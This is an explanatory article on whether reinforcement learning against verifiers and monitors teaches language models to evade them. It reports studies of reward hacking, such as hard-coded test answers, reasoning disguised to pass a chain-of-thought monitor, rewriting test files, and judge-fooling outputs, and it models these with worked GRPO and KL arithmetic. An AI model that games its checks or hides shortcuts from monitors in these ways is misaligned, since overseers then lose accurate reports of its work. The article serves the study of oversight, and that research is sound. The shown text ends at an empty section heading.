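# Whether a model can be made to pursue a verifier's feedback without learning to evade the verifier

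## What verifiers do, and what counts as evading one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For some years the scores came mainly from people, or from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences. Many now come from automatic checks, in which a program runs the model's code or compares its final answer with an answer key, or another model grades its essay. A verifier is any automatic procedure that reads a record of a model's work and returns a verdict on it.

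Automatic verdicts are cheap and need no human labelling. Much of the evidence in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, weighs against what the survey describes as a widespread assumption among developers that these verdicts are hard to game. A model can raise its score by doing the task better, or by producing work that the verifier passes but the designers would reject on a closer look. The score alone cannot show which has happened.

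### From a verdict to a changed model

A small coding task might ask for a function that counts the vowels in a word. The prompt includes two tests, which require 3 for "banana" and 0 for "sky". A third test, which requires 4 for "queue", is hidden and doesn't affect training. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built a training environment this way from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

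A model asked to count the vowels in a word might write one of three programs. The counting program goes through the word and counts them. The open lookup returns 3 if the word is "banana" and 0 if it is "sky", without counting, and the model describes this trick plainly in the reasoning it writes beforehand. The disguised lookup uses the same code, but the model explains it as stepping through the letters and comparing each one with a list of vowels.

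During training the model writes a group of attempts at the same prompt. Suppose it writes eight: two counting programs, one open lookup, one disguised lookup, and four programs that fail a visible test. An attempt earns 1 for passing both visible tests and 0 otherwise. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

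With four passes out of eight, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every passing program gets an advantage of +1 and every failing one gets −1. *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, explains that training shifts the model's parameters to make attempts with a higher advantage more probable.

Both lookups receive the same +1 as the counting programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, every advantage is zero if all eight attempts pass, and the model learns nothing from the group, however bad some of the passing programs are.

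A monitor is a verifier that flags misconduct rather than grading success. If we add one that reads the model's reasoning and cancels the reward of any attempt whose reasoning describes a shortcut, the open lookup's reward drops from 1 to 0. Three of the eight attempts now earn the reward, so the mean falls to 0.375, and the advantages are about +1.29 for those three and −0.77 for the rest. The penalty discourages the open lookup, but it also raises the advantage of the disguised lookup and the counting programs from +1 to +1.29.

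### What the different verifiers read

An answer checker reads only the final answer, and it usually errs by rejecting good work. According to Gupta and Joshi, nearly all the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. These false rejections waste good attempts but don't give a model a way to pass with bad ones.

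Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They don't check other inputs, so they tend to err by accepting wrong programs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

Proof checkers are the strictest of the common verifiers. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a proof that its kernel accepts almost certainly establishes the formal statement. But no proof checker tests whether the formal statement expresses the problem somebody had in mind. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to translate theorems from English into Lean and rewarded any translation that compiled. The model could easily earn that reward with a statement that compiled but asserted nothing.

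For work with no checkable answer, developers use a grading model and a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard way to train on such tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the score is calculated. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the combined weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight. If a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for avoiding a dangerous combination, an answer that omits only the dose scores 7 out of 10. The score depends on how the grader reads each criterion, and graders differ widely in accuracy. Measured against a panel of stronger models, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of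 its judgments on medical answers and 19.8% on science answers, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5% in both fields.

Monitors may read the model's written reasoning, its actions, its output or all of these. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) count both language models and simple keyword detectors as monitors in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. The monitor in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues read the prompt and the reasoning but not the code that followed, so its verdict could be no better than the information in the reasoning.

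A verifier's feedback can be a reward or penalty, a comparison, or a critique. A score or a pass adds to the reward and a penalty subtracts from it, and both reach the model only as a number that makes some attempts more likely than others. A verifier can also compare two attempts and pick the better one. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, switched to comparisons after individual scores had gone wrong. They were training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour, and when one of the scores rated how concerning its findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. A verifier can also write a critique. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the graders explained their judgments in words, but the training used only the score. The researchers later used the explanations to classify the graders' errors. When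 a model does read a critique before another attempt, it gets more information about both the task and the verifier than a number would give it.

### An exact definition

Let V be the verdict on an attempt, and let T be the true standard: whatever the designers want the verdict to track, whether or not anyone can measure it directly. For the vowel task, T requires the right count for every word. An attempt with V = pass and T = fail is a false acceptance, and evasion is behaviour that obtains false acceptances. The verdicts on the three programs look like this, with the hidden test standing in for T:

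| Program | Visible tests | Monitor of the reasoning | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | pass | pass | pass |
| Open lookup | pass | flag | fail |
| Disguised lookup | pass | pass | fail |

The open lookup evades the tests but not the monitor, while the disguised lookup evades both. Evasion is therefore always relative to a particular verifier, so a developer who adds a verifier has to ask whether the model evades that one too.

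A few false acceptances occur in almost any training run and show little about where the run is heading. The quantity to follow is

P(V = pass | T = fail),

the share of failing work that the verifier passes. A model is learning evasion when training makes this share rise. Gupta and Joshi define a verifier's false-positive rate by the same expression. For an ordinary test on a fixed set of cases, such a rate is a property of the test. In training it belongs to the test and the model together, because the tests for "banana" and "sky" never change and the failing programs do.

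The ratio can mislead on its own. Suppose that early in training, 80 of 100 attempts fail the true standard and the verifier passes 8 of those, a share of 10%. Later only 20 fail and the verifier still passes 8, so the share rises to 40%. False acceptances are no more common than before, and the model has mostly learned to count vowels. In another run, 80 attempts still fail at the end and the verifier passes 32 of them. The share is again 40%, but this model has mostly learned lookups. The two runs differ in the frequency of false acceptances among all attempts, which is 8% in the first and 32% in the second. Anwar and colleagues use this frequency as their "hacking rate". Neither number is sufficient alone, so a careful study would report both.

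The share may also rise for reasons other than the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a verifier that worked without an answer key. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the verifier went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17%, so P(V = pass | T = fail) rose from 0.32 to 0.83, even though no model had trained on the verdicts. Stronger models seem to make more plausible mistakes. Because the definition says "training makes", applying it requires a comparison with a similar run in which the verifier had no influence on the reward.

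### Three forms of evasion

The most common form exploits an error in the check. The verifier works as built and reads an accurate record, but its rule accepts some work that fails the true standard, and the model produces such work. Both lookups exploit the visible tests this way. Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. The checker tested only the labels that the rule should produce, and trained models began listing the labels instead of giving a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The error can also be a weakness in the model that judges the work. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, an agent in training learned to place strings of increasingly complex code in its answers. The strings overwhelmed the judging model, which passed bad work until the developers added a check on style.

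A model can exploit a verifier's error only if the error depends on something the model can produce. Gupta and Joshi, following earlier work by Egashira and colleagues, use this to distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If a verifier passed one in ten failing programs at random, a model could not improve a failing program's chances by writing it differently. But if the verifier passed failing programs that contained a certain phrase, the model could get them passed by including that phrase.

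Obfuscation changes what the verifier reads while the misconduct continues. The disguised lookup is obfuscation with respect to the monitor because the code still contains the same two answers and only the explanation has changed. Anwar and colleagues saw this behaviour develop when they rewarded a model both for passing the visible tests and for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning. The model hard-coded fewer answers for roughly the first 400 training steps, then went back to hard-coding with reasoning that the monitor passed. They had first trained the model lightly on examples of test-hacking to make sure it would try both kinds of solution, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often a model would find hard-coding by itself. It does show that a penalty can reduce misconduct at first and later lead the model to conceal it.

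Tampering alters the verifier itself. In the toy task, a program would tamper by rewriting the test file so that anything passes. A model has the opportunity to tamper wherever it works with real tools in the same environment as the code that grades it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues with a test harness that the model could overwrite. Two of eight models learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning alone. In separate experiments with an evaluator open to the same attack, early attempts at tampering sometimes failed and the model went back to ordinary solutions, but tampering later returned and succeeded, most readily where honest solutions rarely earned reward. In the worst case, a small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

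Different forms of evasion need different fixes. More tests would catch a lookup but wouldn't stop a program that can delete tests. Locking the test files stops that program but not the disguised lookup. One attempt may also combine forms. The disguised lookup, for example, exploits the tests and obfuscates its code to get past the monitor.

### Cases that strain the definition

Consider a program that really counts vowels but leaves the letter u off its list by mistake. It returns 3 for "banana", 0 for "sky" and 2 for "queue", so its row in the table would be identical to that of the disguised lookup. The definition counts it as a false acceptance because an honest mistake is no more useful to someone who needs vowels counted. Whether the run is teaching evasion depends on whether such mistakes become more common, and they may not. The original tests for MBPP are known to let wrong programs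 through, and Gupta and Joshi report that training on them inflated the reward and left accuracy on separate problems unchanged. The model kept making mistakes that the tests missed, but false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

A student who writes to the mark scheme and also learns the subject is harder to classify, and this case is probably the normal one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on scores from either a weak or a strong rubric grader. At regular checkpoints, they asked a stronger panel of three models about the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. Under the weak grader, the panel's own score for the answers rose for a while, so the model did improve. But the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Under the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. This measure is the share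 of new passes that are wrong, whereas P(V = pass | T = fail), defined above, is the share of wrong work that passes. The share of wrong new passes is more informative about the mixed student because it evaluates the newly gained marks. By the end of training with the weak grader, there were still about a third of these that the panel did not unanimously reject.

The same experiments show that whether a model counts as evading its verifier depends on the choice of T, so a claim of evasion can be only as definite as T is. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recounts one comparison. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who had no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained answers were more complete, but less concise and less often correct. About 90% of the rubric's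 weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something. If T means "satisfies the rubric, strictly read", most of those answers were good and the model had evaded nothing. If T means "is a good answer to a medical question", many of them were false acceptances, and even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would have passed them. The second reading is closer to what the designers wanted, but nobody had written it down.

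A model that used to mention shortcuts in its reasoning and no longer does may have stopped taking them, in which case the monitor's clean verdicts are correct and the training has worked, or it may be taking them without mentioning them. The monitor's record is the same in both cases. The first explanation is sometimes true, as in the first 400 steps of the MBPP run, when the model was hard-coding less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examined a small training run in which the reward had acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that go with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. For a monitor that relied on such mentions alone, this share is a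 direct measurement of P(V = pass | T = fail), and it tripled. Google also made the comparison that the definition requires, and found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run without pressure on the reasoning.

Nothing so far requires the model to have a goal or a plan, and neither does the rule that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours spread. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, with an average advantage of A, each round of training increases its weight by an amount proportional to π × A. Applied to the eight attempts above, with the monitor switched on, the rule gives the counting programs a gain of 0.25 × 1.29 and the disguised lookup a gain of 0.125 × 1.29. The counting programs gain twice as much only because the model happened to write two of them. If it had started out writing mostly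 disguised lookups, the lookups would have gained more.

Some real cases look just as mindless. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a judge that returned only yes or no on mathematics problems. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which the judge sometimes passed. In another experiment, more than 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", an opening that the judge tended to approve. Both models had learned evasion in the sense defined here, though it would be strange to credit either with a scheme.

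Whether a model intends to evade its verifier is a separate question. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker* (vigji, 2026) defines a reward seeker as a model that has come to care about whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. This is a claim about motive, and it leads to different predictions about what the model will do in a new setting. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI had devised a test for reward seeking that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, then measures which of them the model tries to please. When vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after training on automatic verdicts, the original effect did not appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal account of the pressures that make any trait, well-meant or not, more common during training.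 Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from incentives that we should expect pressure toward evasion whenever an imperfect monitor assigns the penalties.

### The need for a second judge

The definition depends on T, whether an attempt actually succeeded, but the verifier reports only V, whether the attempt passed. The verifier's data alone can't give P(V = pass | T = fail), because they don't distinguish failed attempts that passed from real successes. Someone has to recheck the passes with a more accurate method.

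Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a model's explanations can be scored exactly. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, based on ten features such as the user's role or the tool in question. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features determine each decision. The researchers then trained the model on a flawed verifier that gave full marks whenever the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing unnecessary features did not lower the score, and the model learned to include them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. By the end, the verifier's score was 0.940, and a developer who saw only that score would have thought the training a clear success.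 But the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, while training on the exact score itself raised it to an average of 0.871.

Second judges are rarely that exact, and most are substitutes for the true standard. The easiest substitute is a hidden test. The "queue" test works only because the model never trains on it; if it were visible, the model would add a third line to its lookup. It is also a small sample of the true standard, and a program that returned 4 for every unfamiliar word would pass it. Another approach is to plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in command-line tasks. Because the designers know every planted weakness, software can record each use of one with certainty. But the count covers only planted loopholes, and a model may find others.

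When the second judge is another language model, its mistakes affect the measurement. Mahmoud and colleagues call their panel a stronger reference but "not ground truth"; its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. They counted a credit as wrong only when all three members rejected it, so their count of wrong credits is more likely too low than too high. Larger test suites, by contrast, overcount false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but that on inspection only about half of such apparent false acceptances were wrong programs.

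Several judges are not necessarily better than one, because models tend to err on the same cases. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much independent information as two. The survey also describes training runs in which outputs that fooled the training judge also fooled the supposedly better judge kept for evaluation. A second judge is useful when it is right where the first is wrong, and its average accuracy on ordinary work is a poor measure of that. The survey therefore recommends reporting a trusted score beside the training score, and measuring the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

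## Why training on a verifier's score can teach evasion

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect such AI to end in disaster. He wrote that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

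The item is two sentences long and describes no mechanism. It also leaves open how large each part is, which a developer would need to know. If the training removes most bad thoughts and hides a few, it may be worth doing. If it hides most of them, the detector has become useless. Researchers still disagree about whether to train on such detectors at all, but the reasoning covers any verifier, including a set of unit tests. It needs four premises:

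1. The verifier makes some false acceptances.
2. Training comes across behaviour that obtains them.
3. That behaviour pays at least as well as honest work.
4. The update strengthens whatever scored, whatever the reason it scored.

The argument needs all four, and each of them is open to objection.

### A more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

One reply is to build a better verifier, since training can't find false acceptances that don't exist. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tried this on mathematics problems with known answers. Checkers built from hand-written rules reject many right answers, so the researchers had a small language model recheck the answers the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, the model being trained averaged 58.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% under the rules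 alone.

They then fine-tuned the small verifier to make it more accurate. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of its passes that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of right answers that it passed) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But about 450 iterations into training with the improved verifier, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, a stronger second judge, did not rise with it. The model had started to submit single characters, such as an opening bracket, or long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier passed them. Accuracy then fell and the run collapsed. In the run with the less accurate verifier, the reward stayed in line with GPT-4o's score throughout.

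Huang and colleagues also attacked a range of verifiers directly, with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Fine-tuning had made their own verifier more vulnerable to most of the kinds they highlight. For example, opening with a claim that the answer is correct worked 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Gibberish worked only half as often as before, even though it was one of the two tricks the model had found during training, so the fixed set of attacks was an imperfect guide to what the model would do.

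A verifier can be both accurate and robust. Two verifiers from another group, which give a verdict without reasoning first, passed about 1% or less of the deceptive answers in each highlighted category, and the larger one was also among the most accurate. But accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure robustness, because ordinary answers contain few of the cases that training will push the model toward.

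### When errors change the ranking

Some imperfect verifiers are safe to train on, and theory gives a fairly exact account of which. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a stand-in reward makes reward hacking impossible. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by a route that fails the true standard. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, for what to do in each situation. A stand-in reward is hackable if there are two policies A and B such that

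stand-in(A) < stand-in(B), but true(A) > true(B),

where each term is an expected reward. Moving from A to B then looks like progress and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the stand-in reward gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2. If the stand-in gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner prefers, so this stand-in looks safe.

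The stand-in stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 points on both the stand-in's scale and the owner's. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen averages 0 on the stand-in's scale and 1 on the owner's. The first robot therefore scores higher on the stand-in's scale, even though the second is better for the owner.

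The general theorem relies on mixtures like these. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing, so two rewards that never disagree about any mixture must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include all small variations on some policy, a stand-in reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy as the true reward does. This condition holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. With a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable stand-in that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A language model gives every possible output a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities by small amounts, so the stricter result seems to apply.

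*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it, and proposes using the term "hacking" only when the true reward falls below some threshold. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, calling their definition arguably too strict and warning that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking. Their theorem establishes that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one.

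A verifier can make many errors and still meet the theorem's condition, provided the errors are random. Let TPR be the share of good work that it passes and FPR the share of bad work that it passes, which is the quantity P(V = pass | T = fail) from the previous section. Suppose that both are the same for every kind of behaviour. A behaviour that succeeds with probability s then earns on average

s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + J × s, where J = TPR − FPR.

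Expected reward rises linearly with the success rate s whenever J, the TPR minus the FPR, is positive, so the verifier ranks all behaviours as a perfect one would. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, J is 0.85. Honest work that succeeds 80% of the time receives an expected reward of 0.73, and a lookup that never succeeds receives 0.05. Gupta and Joshi note that subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant FPR and leaves a learning signal scaled by J.

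Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Rate or Fate?* by flipping verdicts at random while training a small model to write Python. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
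| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model still learned from a verifier that passed 70% of wrong programs, because that verifier also passed all of the right ones. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verifiers would eventually have matched the one with a clean verifier, as the theory predicts when nothing else constrains training. Some other models tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points with 40% flipped.

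The calculation changes when the verifier's errors depend on behaviour. Each behaviour b then has its own error rates, and its expected reward is FPR_b + J_b × s_b. For the lookup in the vowel task, s_b is 0 but FPR_b is 1, because it always passes the two visible tests. It therefore earns 1.00, while the honest work earns 0.73. An average measured before training can easily hide this. If lookups make up 1% of the failing programs and the other failing programs pass 5% of the time, the overall FPR is only about 6% and J is 0.84, so the verifier would look excellent.

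In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. In one set of runs, the checker also passed any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with the clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly calculated properly, while the model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling Python code and invented the output.

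To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed with the perfect checker, of the attempts that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value faded away during training. The overall error rate was a much weaker predictor. In another test, the checker passed answers that were close to the right one. Narrowing this tolerance to one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate, but the model ended up worse, apparently because the checker now pushed the model's estimates in one direction.

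Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from their 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. This distinction reconciles some seemingly contradictory claims, such as that imperfect verifiers are good enough and that noisy rewards are destructive. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

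Nearly every verifier accepts some outputs it should reject, but the argument also requires that these false acceptances depend on what the model does. Unit tests, grading models and rubric graders all make errors of this sort.

### Whether training finds the error

The less accurate verifier in the mathematics experiment was also exploitable. When Huang and colleagues attacked it directly, it passed about a fifth of the gibberish answers and nearly a quarter of the answers made of empty symbols, but the model trained with it never exploited these weaknesses.

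Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviours that the model tries. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Real language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so in practice it matters how often a behaviour appears. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 attempts at each of 500 steps, for a total of 128,000. In a run of that size, a behaviour that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts will appear about 13 times if nothing changes its frequency. A behaviour produced once in a million attempts has only a 12% chance of appearing at least once.

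Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found by accident, in *Countdown-Code*, that very little is needed to move a behaviour from the second group to the first. In their task the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change the target or rewrite the test so that anything passes. A program can easily compute the true standard by checking the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

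Only two of the eight models in the previous section learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers repeated the experiment with the other six, but first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. This is a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it had occasionally cheated without being told to. The researchers had followed the usual practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, so about 190 of the solutions (1.2%) were cheats.

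The cheating rate of all six models was still near zero when reinforcement learning began. It then rose to between 80% and 90% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without demonstrations changed the target number. The demonstrations seem to have taught a particular method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheats from the imitation set and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero, which is good evidence that the demonstrations caused it.

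The cheating also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a monitor judged 4% of the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's test-passing programs to be cheats, and 41% after the model was trained on Countdown-Code. The cheating programs hard-coded the visible answers, which is a different trick from the one used in the puzzles. So a behaviour too rare to matter in one training environment may be common by the time the model reaches the next.

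But models often fail to discover exploits. Llama-3.1-8B imitated the same contaminated solutions and still hardly ever cheated. EleutherAI, an open research group, reports a negative result in *Investigating reward hacking*, even though it was trying to produce reward hacking in order to study it. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, and the problem descriptions included hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. It then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly or not at all. In one run the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

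In a further experiment, EleutherAI measured models' ability to exploit a verifier separately from their tendency to do so. After training on examples of 13 exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each carried out about 35% of a new set of exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

Both studies used Qwen3-8B. It barely learned to exploit verifiers in EleutherAI's environment, but it cheated in most of its attempts on Countdown-Code after being trained to imitate a set of examples, 1.2% of which were cheats. The comparison is loose because the environments differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model's resistance to cheating depends heavily on its earlier training. The models in these studies are also small. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit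 it, so the failures to find exploits are weak evidence that stronger models would miss them too.

### What evasion has to pay

When a model finds a behaviour that evades the verifier, whether that behaviour spreads depends on what else earns reward. In the group of eight attempts from the previous section, GRPO gives an evading attempt an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one that passes. The advantage drops to +0.77 if four honest attempts also pass, and to zero if all seven others do. Training therefore reinforces the evasion strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve, and little or not at all on problems that it can.

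A simple formula shows where this leads over a whole run. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p₀) over the model's outputs, where p₀ is an output's starting probability and p its new one. *Advantage Matching* (2026) describes the purpose as keeping the desirable features of the starting model and limiting over-optimisation of the reward. Training then tries to maximise

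average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is log p = log p₀ + r/β + a constant, and therefore

p ∝ p₀ × exp(r/β).

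*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature. The formula also roughly models training without a penalty. Rad and colleagues show that one idealised training step multiplies each behaviour's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage. If the rewards stay fixed, many such steps together give the same formula, with 1/β as the total amount of training.

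The formula depends only on how common a behaviour was and how much reward it received, not on how it got the reward. This is the fourth premise in mathematical form.

Now suppose that a model starts with 90% honest work, 9% open shortcuts and 1% disguised shortcuts. The tasks are hard, so honest work earns only 0.3 on average. The verifier catches most open shortcuts, which earn 0.2, and misses most disguised ones, which earn 0.9. With β = 0.1, the weights are

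- honest work: 0.90 × e³ = 18.1
- open shortcuts: 0.09 × e² = 0.7
- disguised shortcuts: 0.01 × e⁹ = 81.0

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights shows that disguised shortcuts make up 81% of the model's behaviour. If honest work earns 0.95 instead and nothing else changes, its weight grows to about 12,000 and the disguised shortcuts' share falls below 1%. The table gives two more cases.

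| Reward for honest work | β | Honest work | Open shortcuts | Disguised shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 18.1% | 0.7% | 81.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 98.9% | under 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 89.4% | 7.3% | 3.3% |

When honest work and disguised shortcuts both earn 0.90, the shortcuts persist but become no more common relative to honest work. The premise that evasion scores "at least as well" is therefore enough to explain why evasion persists, but not why it would overtake honest work. Because evasion is rarer, its extra reward must exceed β × ln(0.90/0.01), which is 0.45 here, for it to overtake honest work. The gap in the first row is 0.6, which exceeds that threshold.

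In the third row, both parts of Yudkowsky's claim hold. Training cuts shortcuts of all kinds from 10% of attempts to 0.7%, a great improvement for a developer who only wants fewer of them. But the share of shortcuts that are disguised rises from 10% to 99%, so a developer who relied on the same verifier to catch the remaining ones would now miss most of them.

Evasion may also bring little reward because it works only some of the time. Gupta and Joshi mention a planted error that took effect half the times the model triggered it, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

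In the last row of the table, a stronger penalty holds the disguised shortcuts to 3.3%, but the average reward rises only from 0.297 to 0.312, so the model has learned almost nothing. The penalty applies to any move away from the starting model, including improvement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty only opposes the reward's pressure to narrow a model's outputs, and that developers have to tune it carefully. Rad and colleagues find that under a misleading verifier, one with J below zero, the penalty prevents total collapse, but the model still ends up worse than it started. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the penalty is very weak, the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and training tends to concentrate on a few outputs that pass.

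Among other simplifications, the formula treats behaviours as separate, but a network's behaviours share parameters, so strengthening one can strengthen others. In the "python" runs, for example, the checker rewarded a word, and the model learned a way of working associated with that word.

Factors other than reward also affect what an update strengthens. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. A random reward has J = 0 and should teach nothing. One proposed explanation is that a limit on step size in the training algorithm favours habits the model already has. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Models from other families gained little or got worse. The dispute is unresolved, but an update that strengthens existing habits regardless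 of reward would also strengthen an existing habit of cheating.

### Which premises a designer can break

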